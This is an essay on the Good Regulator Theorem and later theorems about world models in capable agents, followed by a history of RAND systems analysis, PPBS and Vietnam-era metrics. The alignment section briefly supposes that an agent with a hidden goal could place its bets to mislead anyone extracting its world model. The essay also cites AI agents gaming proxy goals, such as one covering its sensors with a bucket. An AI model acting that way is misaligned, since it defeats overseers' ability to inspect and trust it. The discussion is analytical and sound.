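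The regulator therefore does equally well with any of those responses, so we can keep one and discard the rest. This leaves a rule that assigns exactly one response to each state, which is a function h from S to R. Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator, and they call it a model because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping h". The theorem proves only that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state.

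### Two heated rooms

Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild, and a heater has the following effect on a room:

| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| Mild day | 30 °C | 20 °C |

A caretaker who never heats the room on mild days, but forgets to heat it on one cold day in ten, keeps it at 20 degrees on 95 per cent of days, so the entropy of the room's temperature is 0.29 bits. If the caretaker stops forgetting, the entropy drops to zero. The simplest optimal rule is to turn the heater on when it is cold and off when it is mild. Somebody who could see only the heater could work out the weather, so it isn't absurd to call this rule a very small model of the weather.

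Now take a cellar with a heat pump, which works less well in cold weather:

| | Pump on | Pump off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 19 °C | 8 °C |
| Mild day | 21 °C | 8 °C |

Leaving the pump on gives 19 degrees half the time and 21 the other half, an entropy of 1 bit. Leaving it off gives 8 degrees every day, an entropy of zero, so the only optimal rule is to leave it off whatever the weather. This rule is still a function from states to responses, so by Conant and Ashby's definition a pump that is always off is a model of the weather, even though it carries no information about the weather.

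It also leaves people shivering, because low entropy means that outcomes are constant but not necessarily good. Conant and Ashby had started with a more natural criterion, whether the outcome stays within a set of good outcomes. They preferred entropy because it also works for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. Under the earlier criterion, if anything from 18 to 22 degrees counts as good, the caretaker should leave the pump on every day. The cellar is now comfortable, but the response is still constant and needs no knowledge of the weather. The problem with the word "model" therefore doesn't come from the choice of entropy.

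### From the proof to the brain

Conant and Ashby write in their abstract that a regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic" with the system, which normally means that the two match one to one. Their proof shows only that the regulator's response is a function of the system's state, and that function may give the same response to every state. They also concede that some optimal regulators are not models, and describe those as "unnecessarily complex", so the word "every" in the title is wrong even by their own definition. After reviewing many rival definitions of isomorphism, they remark that one could seemingly "make practically any assertion one likes (such as that in our title)" and then adjust the definitions to make it true. They thought their own definition was natural enough to avoid this problem, but the example of the unplugged heat pump suggests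 that it is not.

The proof also gives the regulator perfect information. Conant and Ashby's example of how a cow keeps its blood warm explains well why it helps to sense disturbances early. One centre in the cow's brain generates more heat only after the blood cools, so it can never keep the temperature perfectly constant. But when a stream of ice-cold air hits the cow, nerves in the skin detect it, and the blood gets warmer without cooling first. In the proof, however, the regulator responds to the state of the system itself, so it never has to infer that state from signals, which is the difficult part of modelling.

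They nevertheless concluded that they had founded a "theoretical neurology", and that nobody could still question "whether the brain models its environment: it must". This was overreach, as Ashby's claims about Hitler's Germany had been. The brain gets most of its information indirectly and has to remember it, and the theorem doesn't cover indirect information or memory. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) calls the main result "correct but trivial", which is harsh but hard to dispute.

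### A repair: limited memory and many tasks

A more interesting theorem requires a regulator that has to store information. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) describes one that receives data in two stages. It first sees data X and keeps only a summary M. It then sees data Y, which determine its task, and chooses its response using only M and Y.

Suppose the caretaker of a hall reads one of four weather forecasts in the evening, makes a single mark on a slip of paper, and throws the forecast away. Forecasts A, B, C and D imply a 90, 70, 20 and 20 per cent chance of a cold day, respectively. Before dawn the caretaker learns what the hall will be used for and decides whether to heat it. For a lecture, heating is worthwhile if the chance of cold is above 50 per cent. For a dance, the chance must be above 80 per cent, because dancing keeps people warm.

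If the hall hosts only lectures, two marks are enough, one for A or B and one for C or D. If it may also host a dance, the caretaker needs a third mark, because A and B now require different decisions. C and D can still share a mark, since they imply the same chance of cold. The caretaker now has exactly one mark for each chance of cold that the forecasts can imply.

Wentworth proves this in general, assuming that the regulator makes the decisions with the highest expected utility and that M contains as little information as possible. The tasks must also be varied enough that whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for the system's states, the best decision differs in at least one task. Under these conditions, two values of X get the same M if and only if they imply the same probabilities, so M is equivalent to the posterior distribution, the probabilities of the system's states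 given X.

This is a much better sense of "model", because M holds everything that X reveals about the system and nothing else. An unplugged heat pump isn't a model in this sense. But the conditions are demanding. Real AI systems make suboptimal decisions, and nothing forces them to store only the minimum. The equivalence also allows any labels. The caretaker's marks could be a circle, a cross and a star, so the theorem doesn't imply that parts of the memory correspond to parts of the weather.

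*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original theorem's proof to cases where the response and the state don't fully determine the outcome.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple robots and simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model inside. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers these as well. They assume that the agent and its environment change in discrete steps and without randomness, but not that the agent is optimal or simple. An agent is a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once it is inside.

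Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, it warms through 20 to 21, where the heater turns off, then cools through 20 to 19, where the heater turns on and the cycle repeats. An observer can therefore attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21.

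These beliefs change as they should. If the thermostat is on and believes the temperature is 19 or 20, it should expect 20 or 21 after a minute of heating. A reading of 21 then rules out 20, and the thermostat turns off. When it is off, it believes the temperature is 20 or 21. This new belief is less precise than the evidence, but the definition lets an agent forget information.

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it in this way, with the beliefs always implying that the goal is satisfied. The result holds for every good regulator, even a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so one unchanging belief. They accept this and distinguish trivial models like the doorstop's from rich ones like those of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone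 designing a regulator should begin by building a model.

They also stress that the observer chooses where the agent ends, what its goal is, and which set of joint states to use, so another observer could attribute different goals and beliefs to the same machine. This is a sensible way to study organisms, but someone worried about an AI system wants to know what it will do in new situations, and an attributed goal that fits its behaviour so far isn't enough to predict that.

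### Robust decisions and causes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to keep making good decisions after its environment changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to learn how to treat them, so they must already know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

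The theorem covers a single decision that directly affects the utility but doesn't change the rest of the environment, as when a doctor classifies patients by risk. The best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities. The agent must choose well after any local intervention, which changes one variable by a rule that ignores the others, such as fixing its value or adding a constant to it. It must also choose well under every random mixture of such interventions, though it is told which one has occurred.

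If the agent always chooses optimally, its decisions in all these cases are enough to calculate the complete causal structure, with its probabilities, of everything that influences the utility. The method is to vary the mixture of interventions until the agent's best decision changes. The mixture at which it changes gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. This works in "almost all" environments, meaning that it fails only when the numbers are finely tuned.

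If the agent is slightly suboptimal, the calculated probabilities are slightly wrong, with an error that grows in proportion to the agent's regret when that regret is small. Regret is how far the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. Weak causal links may be missing from the resulting model. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

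They fairly call the result "a more precise, causal good regulator theorem", but no person or machine copes with every intervention on every variable. They expect agents that cope with fewer changes to reveal less complete causal knowledge, though they don't prove how much less. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove one restriction by extending the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and uses tools.

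### Extracting a world model from a capable agent

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that handles many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. It is given a goal as an instruction and acts without randomness. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. The theorem requires only this competence, not the consistent preferences that coherence theorems assume.

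Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state, and P̂ the estimate that an outsider calculates from the agent's choices. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The outsider gets the estimate by offering the agent bets. Suppose pressing a stiff button starts a heater 70 per cent of the time. The agent's goal is to press the button ten times and win its bet. Its first move commits it to betting either that the heater will start at most k times or that it will start more than k times. When k is 6, "at most" has a 35 per cent chance of winning, so a good agent chooses "more than". When k is 7, "at most" has a 62 per cent chance, so the agent should switch. From the switch at 7 out of 10, the outsider can infer that P is about 0.7.

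With δ at 0.1, the bound on the error is as follows:

| Depth of goals, n | True probability 0.5 | True probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.745 | 0.148 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

An agent that handles deep goals must therefore have accurate information about common events, but not necessarily about rare ones. At a depth of 101, the possible error for an event with a 1% probability is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn such events. This is unfortunate for safety, where rare accidents can matter most.

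The result does not cover short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals they must reach in the next step. Such an agent can be optimal without knowing the probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that no method can extract even partial information about those probabilities from its choices. The unplugged heat pump is an example. Richens and colleagues criticise the good regulator theorem for counting constant policies like the heat pump's as models.

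They also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. But the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, which suggests the worst-case assumption is stronger than necessary.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that it is. A low average failure rate on the bets is enough, even for agents that act partly at random. Nayebi also covers agents that can't see the full state of their environment. If the tasks clearly separate two histories, a competent agent must distinguish them in its memory. But no theorem can show that an agent must track differences its goals never test, so what it must know depends on its tasks.

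In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) also extends the result to random choices and hidden states, and acknowledges how odd this is. After the first move, an agent can satisfy the goals in the proof by wandering at random until it has made all its attempts. It only has to understand the arithmetic of the bet. It may even achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, an optimal agent needs no knowledge of the environment's probabilities.

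### What this offers alignment

In all of these theorems, somebody other than the agent supplies the goal. Conant and Ashby choose low entropy as the goal, Virgo and colleagues let the observer decide, and Richens and Everitt assume that the utility function is known. Richens and colleagues compare their method with two others. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model, and their method infers a world model from a policy and its goals.

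The theorems can therefore provide evidence that a capable agent has a world model, but not evidence about its goals. The agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing unwatered tomatoes could have had an excellent world model. An agent with a hidden goal might also place its bets to mislead whoever was extracting its model. It would then fail at the goals it was given, so the extracted model's accuracy would no longer be guaranteed.

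A world model would still be valuable. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI need one to check what a plan would lead to, and people may be unable to write an accurate one for a complicated environment. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting it from the AI system itself, and point out that the extracted model becomes more accurate as the system gets better at long tasks, which is also when the danger grows. But their method needs a list of the environment's states, which nobody has for a hospital or a power grid, and they leave scalable methods to future work.

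Arguably, a theory should develop this way. Critics identified exactly what was wrong with the 1970 theorem, and later researchers built the remedies into their assumptions. Richens and colleagues used the theorem about short-sighted agents to show where their result no longer applies, and they listed hidden states as an open problem. Cifuentes and Nayebi both worked on that problem within a year. Cybernetics rarely developed this way after it left engineering.

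But researchers still read too much into these theorems. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one. The 2025 theorem uses "contain" in this broad sense. A huge table listing the right first move for every bet would contain a world model, because an outsider could calculate the probabilities from it, even if nothing in the agent ever used them to predict or plan. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the model exists, not how the agent uses it. Yet they also suggest that their theorem could explain how imagination, social understanding and other human abilities evolved, and could make several existing theories of this unnecessary. This suggestion goes far beyond the theorem, which assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities,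 and resembles what Conant and Ashby said about the brain.

The mathematics has improved more than the way people use it. In the theorems about long tasks, a constant response no longer counts as a model, and anyone applying them to a particular AI system can at least look up which conditions to check. Nayebi's condition is probably the most useful to check, because developers can find out which tasks they trained and tested a system on, but not whether it would succeed at every goal of depth 100.

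## The criterion: systems analysis from bomber fleets to government budgets

In the theorems about regulators and models, somebody outside the mathematics supplies the goal. The economists and engineers who advised the US Air Force after the Second World War had to choose a goal themselves before they could calculate which air force was best. Their method, systems analysis, ranks options by a chosen quantity called the criterion. Officials later applied it across the whole Pentagon and then the federal government, and it worked much better for some of these uses than for others.

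### From wartime operations research to systems analysis

Systems analysis grew out of operations research, in which wartime scientists studied how to make better use of equipment the armed forces already had. The British physicist Patrick Blackett and others asked, for example, whether Atlantic convoys should be large or small, and whether Coastal Command should paint its night-flying bombers black or white. As CSBA's *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* points out, combat quickly showed whether the advice was good. Blackett also thought that analysts had to know the work firsthand. In a 1953 lecture he described them as scientists who had "soaked themselves in the atmosphere of an operational command" (quoted in CASTAC's *Negotiating Expertise*).

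The Army Air Forces founded Project RAND in December 1945 to keep scientists working on military problems in peacetime. It became an independent non-profit corporation in 1948. Its analysts faced harder questions than Blackett had, because the Air Force would have to keep the bomber it chose for 10 to 15 years or more, and they could not check their predictions about nuclear war in combat. Some people around RAND were still more ambitious than Blackett had been. In January 1946 Warren Weaver, who had run a large wartime applied mathematics programme, wrote a classified essay on a mathematical science of warfare that would measure the "military worth" of weapons and plans. RAND's managers hoped that their first big study of bombers would turn this idea into a working method.

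A systems analysis has five parts: an objective, a list of options, an estimate of what each option costs, a model that predicts what each would achieve, and a criterion for ranking them. Suppose the objective is to destroy 90 targets and the options are two fleets of bombers:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets destroyed | 90 | 90 |
| Cost | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Crew members lost | 600 | 150 |
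| Targets per $1 billion | 90 | 75 |
| Targets per 100 crew members lost | 15 | 60 |

Fleet A is better on targets per dollar and fleet B on targets per crew member lost. To combine the two measures, the analyst needs a value v, in millions of dollars, for a crew member's life. The total cost in millions is then 1,000 + 600v for fleet A and 1,200 + 150v for fleet B. These are equal when 450v = 200, which makes v about 0.44, or $440,000. Fleet B is the better buy if v is higher than that, and fleet A if it is lower. More accurate data on the aircraft might move this threshold, but the Air Force would still have to decide how much to value a crew member's life.

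### Paxson's bombers

By mid-1947 RAND had put the mathematician Edwin Paxson in charge of its study of how to bomb the Soviet Union. He tried to turn every part of an atomic attack into equations, and the work kept growing. Finding the best aircraft design alone would have taken well over a hundred equations. Paxson and his assistant Edward Quade also used game theory to analyse duels between bombers and fighters. They calculated that a fighter in a certain position would shoot down the bomber 60 per cent of the time, but fighters in roughly that position had succeeded only 2 per cent of the time in the Second World War.

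With a deadline approaching, Paxson narrowed the question to which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in a single initial strike, given a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed budget to buy and run the force for four years. According to CSBA, the report he finished in March 1950 still covered 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber. He ranked them by damage per dollar, per pound of aircraft lost, and per aircrew lost.

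A turboprop, a plane whose turbine engines drive propellers, ranked first because it was cheap and had a good range. But its best weight depended on the ratio used. It was about 107,000 pounds under the first two ratios and about 170,000 under the third.

The Air Force rejected the advice. It had already ordered 87 B-47 jet bombers and settled on an all-jet design for the B-52. Staff at its Air University also attacked Paxson's assumptions. He had assumed a small budget, and they argued that jets would be more efficient with more money. He had also assumed a single strike, so the study ignored the value of bombers that survived and could fly again. The White House had proposed a defence budget of $14.3 billion for fiscal year 1950, but after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the figure for 1951 rose to over $47 billion. The study had also assumed that the United States would have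 only fission bombs as late as 1960, but the country tested a thermonuclear device in 1952.

CSBA thinks the Air Force was right, and cites the long life of the B-52, which still flies. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the B-52 proved useful for decades in missions Paxson hadn't been asked to study, and nobody found out which aircraft would have been better at the one he did study. A turboprop was also a plausible choice, and the Soviet Union used turboprops on its own long-range bomber, the Tu-95, which Russia still flies. The clearer fault in the recommendation is that it relied on guesses about budgets and bombs that were out of date within three years.

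In 1952, RAND's managers gave up the goal of a complete science of warfare. The Air Force had meanwhile come to value systems analysis, despite disliking the result, because analyses that looked rigorous helped it compete with the Navy for money.

### Wohlstetter's bases

RAND's best-known success began with a dull request in 1951, when the Air Force wanted advice on where to build overseas bases for its bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, then a consultant at RAND, nearly turned the work down. He took it on after realising that the Soviet Union would become increasingly able to destroy bombers on the ground. The important question was then how to base and operate the whole force, including where to build.

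Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, compared four ways of basing the bombers planned for 1956 to 1961. In wartime, the bombers could operate from overseas bases close to the Soviet Union, from overseas bases further back, from the United States with refuelling in the air, or from the United States with brief stops overseas to refuel.

A B-47 could fly out 1,750 nautical miles and return, but the targets were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 miles from the United States. Refuelling in the air could extend the plane's radius to 3,600 miles at three times the cost, or to 5,200 miles at ten times. Basing the planes overseas was cheaper, but Wohlstetter and colleagues expected that a surprise attack would damage most of the force if it were based there as the Air Force had planned. They recommended landing overseas only to refuel, which kept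 the cost down and exposed each bomber for only a small fraction of the time.

The Air Force accepted this, and Quade later credited the study with saving a billion dollars of construction overseas. Some of that saving might have happened anyway. Wohlstetter and colleagues write that the Air Force's plans already had many elements of the system they preferred and were moving closer to it. No war tested this advice either, but it depended much less than Paxson's on predicting one particular war. The recommended system did well across a wide range of possible conflicts, and a bomber that the enemy destroys on the ground is useless by almost any criterion.

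Wohlstetter also arrived at his criterion differently. Paxson fixed his ratios and then searched through 400,000 combinations. Wohlstetter compared four main systems, and his colleague Andrew Marshall recalled that the main criterion, whether enough bombers would survive a surprise attack to strike back, emerged only during the study. The team gave the Air Force 92 briefings as the work went on. Szalai, in a thesis on RAND's early work, argues that RAND's ideas about bombing and deterrence lasted more because they suited "scientific" and "rational" storylines than because they matched reality. The bombers really were vulnerable, but the appeal of those storylines may explain some of the study's fame.

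### The criterion problem

In January 1951 six members of RAND, including the economists Charles Hitch and Armen Alchian, wrote a paper called *What Is the Best System?* They argued that to choose the best weapons, an analyst would need a function that measured everything society gained and lost by having them. They didn't have this function and didn't know how to derive it. Analysts therefore had to use a substitute, and the difficulty of choosing one is called the criterion problem. The paper said there could be "no escape from the need for judgment" in that choice (quoted by CSBA).

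McKean (1953), another RAND economist, calls the substitute a "proximate" criterion in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, and illustrates the danger with a joke about a motorcycle policeman. A driver he keeps catching has his car modified to do 120 miles an hour. The next time the policeman is about to catch him, the driver speeds away. The policeman has been judging his progress by how fast the gap is closing, so he concludes that his motorcycle has stopped and gets off to check it. His criterion had worked well until the driver did something new. The AI agent that learned to harvest trees as fast as possible had a similar problem once trees became scarce.

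Ratios such as Paxson's are especially misleading because they ignore scale. McKean later gave the example of one bombing system that destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another that destroys 200 for $50 billion. The first has the better ratio, 10 targets per billion dollars against 4, but a country that bought it might lose a war because it destroyed too few targets. Fixing either the budget or the number of targets avoids this problem, but someone must then decide how large that budget or number should be.

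In a large organisation, nobody at the top can make every decision, so each department chooses among the options in front of it. Hitch and McKean call this suboptimisation. It is unavoidable, but it does harm when a department's criterion conflicts with the organisation's aims. Suppose an Air Force depot wants to minimise the cost of repairing an engine. By waiting until it has 20 broken engines to start repairs, it saves $40,000 a month, but three more bombers sit idle on average. If keeping an extra bomber available costs $50,000 a month, the Air Force loses $150,000 a month to save $40,000.

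McKean didn't think science could remove the problem. An analyst can consider only some of the options and some of the events that might upset them, and has to use an imperfect criterion. He warned that some of the resulting recommendations might be worse than flipping a coin.

### Warnings from inside RAND

Hitch (1953) complained in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* that analysts usually "solved" the criterion problem by taking the first plausible measure that came to mind. He thought their quantitative methods might prove "worse than useless" to government and industry unless they learned to choose better measures. He later repeated in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* that the most common fallacies in the field came from the choice of criteria.

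In *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis*, Alchian and Kessel (1954) went further and raised the possibility that systems analyses would "do more harm than good" in decisions about aircraft, unless people used them in a different environment from the one that then seemed to prevail. They were warning about how organisations used the analyses as much as about the analyses themselves.

*B-52 Development and Defense Lessons from Armen Alchian* (Acquisition Talk, 2018) quotes a critique from Alchian's years at RAND in which he gave fuller reasons. He wrote that a systems analysis works out the implications of the information people put into it but does not generate decisions. When that information is uncertain, he argued, a decision-maker should invest in several different weapons as insurance.

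Suppose one design has a 60 per cent chance of working, another has a 50 per cent chance, and their failures are independent. Developing both gives a 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 per cent chance that at least one works, but an analyst who ranks the designs will recommend only the first. Whether the extra 20 percentage points are worth the price of a second project depends on how badly the Air Force needs the weapon. Alchian admitted that nobody could calculate the best amount of diversity in a real case. He also foresaw that critics would be able to show that most of the weapons had been a waste of money.

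According to Acquisition Talk's *Will Thomas on the history and sciences of R&D policy* (2019), the economist Kenneth Arrow, like Alchian, wanted the military to make research decisions in sequence, while systems analysts such as Quade disagreed. With the B-52, for example, the Air Force kept revising its requirements as it learned more, and ended up with a different aircraft from the one it had expected. Paxson's method would have required it to know in 1950 what it learned only by developing the plane.

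### McNamara's Pentagon

In 1961 Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, made Hitch the Pentagon's comptroller. Alain Enthoven, another economist from RAND, came to run its systems analysis office. Enthoven later wrote that by 1961 economists had made the theory of prices and allocation into a "useable instrument for quantitative analysis of problems of choice" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Does blackboard economics translate to defense decisions?* (2021)).

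Enthoven's mathematics was much simpler than Paxson's. Acquisition Talk's *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019) argues that he was naive to expect second-year economics to solve defence problems, but for some problems it was what the Pentagon needed. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith give the estimates they used to judge the size of the nuclear force. Two hundred one-megaton warheads that reached their targets would destroy 72 per cent of Soviet industry, 400 would destroy 76 per cent, and 800 would destroy 77 per cent. Doubling the number from 400 to 800 would therefore add only one percentage point. The calculation couldn't show whether the threat would deter anyone, which was a question for theorists of nuclear bargaining, but it was a good argument against doubling the force to destroy more factories.

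Hitch also introduced the planning-programming-budgeting system (PPBS). A traditional budget lists what an organisation buys, such as salaries, maintenance and supplies. Hitch instead grouped spending by purpose and projected it several years ahead. The Navy's missile submarines had previously competed for money with its other ships, and the Air Force's missiles with its aircraft. PPBS put the submarines and the Air Force's missiles in one programme for strategic forces, so McNamara could compare how well each would do the same job for the money.

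Many officers resented this. Admiral George Anderson, who had just retired as head of the Navy, complained in September 1963 that specialists in the Pentagon were drawing conclusions about fields outside their expertise. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* quotes him and gives the example of the Berlin Airlift, which carried more than a million and a half tons of coal by plane. The airlift was absurd when measured by cost per ton, but its aim was to keep West Berlin out of Soviet hands, and by that criterion it was a bargain. The example counts against bad criteria more than against systems analysis, since Hitch had been making the same point for ten years.

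Enthoven and Smith defended systems analysis on the grounds that somebody has to divide up the money anyway. They wanted officials to do it by explicit criteria, comparing real alternatives and using calculations that anyone involved could inspect. They didn't claim that analysis could replace judgment. War on the Rocks' *In Defense of Defense Analysis* argues similarly that without measures of military merit, the armed services would settle budgets by bargaining and arbitrary shares. It also points out that a book often cited against McNamara's methods gives no evidence that those methods made the military less effective. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the methods helped.

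Enthoven and Smith's account of Europe supports them better. Western planners had long compared about 175 Soviet divisions with about 25 NATO ones and despaired of defending Europe without nuclear weapons. Enthoven's analysts counted soldiers, weapons and equipment instead. They found that Soviet divisions were much smaller and that many existed largely on paper, and concluded that the two sides had roughly equal ground forces. Many officers disputed this conclusion, but the analysts had shown that division counts were a poor proxy for military strength.

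### Measuring progress in Vietnam

The Vietnam War had no front line whose movement could show who was winning. General William Westmoreland, who commanded the American forces, tried to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, so the number of enemy dead became a leading measure of progress.

This measure had two faults. First, the officers who reported the count benefited from a high one. Suppose the enemy can replace 100,000 soldiers a year and the army reports 120,000 dead. The strategy seems to be working, but if a third of the reported dead are civilians or made up, only 80,000 soldiers died and the enemy is growing. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed the army generals who had served in Vietnam for his book *The War Managers* (1977). Most said that units often inflated the count, and only 2 per cent considered it a valid measure of progress. Soviet factory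 managers had similar reasons to send false figures to the planners.

The second fault would have remained even with accurate counts. When Enthoven's office studied a sample of firefights, it found that the enemy had started most of them. The enemy could therefore limit its losses by fighting less, and no number of American troops would guarantee that it lost soldiers faster than it could replace them.

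The Americans also tried to measure control of the countryside. From 1967, advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets every month from A to E, using 18 questions about security and development. The advisers were also supposed to improve the hamlets they graded. At the end of 1967 the grades implied that about two-thirds of the population lived in reasonably secure areas. A few weeks later, the Tet Offensive struck cities and towns all over South Vietnam. The attackers mostly bypassed the hamlets, so Tet doesn't directly refute the grades, but it did show that hamlet security was a poor proxy for how much the enemy had weakened.

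Critics often blame all this on systems analysis. Enthoven and Smith reply that their office had little influence on how the army fought, and that the war suffered from too little analysis. They are largely right about their office's role, since Westmoreland's command chose attrition and the systems analysts made the best argument against it. But McNamara's demand for numbers encouraged officers to produce them, creating the kind of environment Alchian and Kessel had worried about.

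### A budget for the whole government

In August 1965 President Johnson announced that civilian agencies would adopt PPBS, which he called "very new and very revolutionary". Each agency had to define its objectives, group its spending by programme, project costs over several years, and compare alternatives.

Some of the resulting studies were useful. In 1966 analysts at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare estimated the cost of preventing a death in various ways. Persuading people to wear seat belts cost less than $100 per death prevented, while tuberculosis control cost more than $20,000. Differences this large are useful to know even if the estimates are rough. But the criterion left out pain and disability, so a programme against arthritis, which disables many people and kills few, would look nearly worthless. And no study of this kind could show how much to spend on health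 and how much on schools or national parks.

In June 1971 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies that they no longer had to submit the documents PPBS required. The political scientist Allen Schick explained the system's end in a 1973 article, "A Death in the Bureaucracy". The White House had imposed it on everyone at once with little preparation. Good analysts and data were scarce, and leaders gave the system little support. Above all, the analysts worked apart from the people who prepared the budget, so agencies wrote their analyses and then budgeted much as before.

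David Novick, who had championed programme budgeting at RAND, gave a similar account in *Program Analysis Revisited* (Novick, 1971). He wrote that managers don't ask for analytical studies unless they are in a crisis, and that recruiting and training analysts had been the largest single problem. On this view, PPBS might have worked with more analysts and more patience.

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought the problem was more fundamental. *PPBS* (Wildavsky, 1967) distinguishes "pure efficiency", which means meeting a given objective as cheaply as possible, from "mixed efficiency", in which the analyst changes the objective to suit the available resources. A technician can do the first, but someone who does the second is also deciding what the government should try to achieve, which is normally decided through politics.

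Wildavsky later added that programme budgets make mistakes harder to correct. A traditional budget has lines for personnel and supplies, which officials can trim without questioning anybody's purpose. In a 1978 article that Acquisition Talk quotes, he argued that when money goes to an objective, officials can hardly abandon the objective without also abandoning the organisation that gets money for it, and that organisation will fight back. This matters a good deal if, as he believed, nobody can foresee the effects of policy well enough to avoid mistakes.

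Harlow (1973) argues in *On the Decline and Possible Fall of PPBS* that the system failed for precisely the reasons its early critics had predicted. The Pentagon offers a partial test, because PPBS had what Schick said the civilian agencies lacked: a determined secretary, skilled analysts and control over the budget. Under these conditions, PPBS was useful for comparing ways of delivering nuclear weapons, but McNamara still couldn't use it to determine how much the country should spend on defence.

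Schick's explanation therefore seems right for narrow choices with an agreed objective, where better staff and support might have saved the system. Wildavsky's seems right for choices between objectives. For those choices, PPBS needed a function that *What Is the Best System?* had said in 1951 it neither had nor knew how to derive. Hitch, who later brought PPBS to the Pentagon, had co-written that paper. Extending the method to the whole government was overreach.

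### Were the analysts naive?

The historian William Thomas, author of *Rational Action* (2015), argues in CASTAC's *Negotiating Expertise* that mathematical theory carried little authority by itself. Analysts had to work closely with decision-makers, who could usually judge whether the advice helped. Much of the theory was too abstract to apply, and its authors often claimed only that it clarified what a decision involved. Thomas thinks other historians have misjudged people like Hitch, whom they usually portray as using abstract mathematics to claim an authority that generals and managers couldn't challenge. He also complains that histories of the subject dwell on failure and cast the historian as its "diagnostician", a remark Richard Cottle quotes in a review in Shen's *Book Reviews* (2016).

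The record at RAND supports much of this. Hitch, McKean and Alchian identified the main weaknesses of systems analysis years before anyone applied it to a whole government, and the Air Force felt free to reject Paxson's bomber. But Thomas writes mostly about operations research, and he concedes that historians don't know how often theorists and decision-makers collaborated successfully. Recognizing the criterion problem also didn't solve it. In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960), Hitch proposed that analysts help clarify the objectives as well as the means. Wohlstetter did this well. But in a government department, people disagree about the objectives because they want different things, so helping to clarify them involves the analyst in politics. James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became defence secretary, made this "highly politicized environment" the subject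 of *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* (1967).

### What remained

A good deal of systems analysis is still in use. The Pentagon kept a version of programme budgeting. Radin, in *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field*, traces the policy analysis offices in American government back to PPBS, and universities later trained people to work in them. Linear programming, a mathematical technique that operations researchers developed after the war, helps companies blend petrol and move goods between warehouses as cheaply as possible. Nearly everyone accepts the criterion in these problems. Harlow noted in 1973 that the productive parts of PPBS didn't need the overall framework.

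Cost-effectiveness analysis is probably the most important method to survive from systems analysis. Health services use it to compare treatments, often by the cost of an extra year of life in good health, a measure that gives some weight to disability as well as death. American safety regulators also openly state a value for preventing a death, which the comparison of two bomber fleets lacked. The Department of Transportation has in recent years set it at more than $10 million, a figure economists base largely on the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. Evidence about pay can't settle what a life is worth, but people who disagree with the department's figure can substitute their own and see whether the recommendation changes.

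## Computer models of cities and of the world

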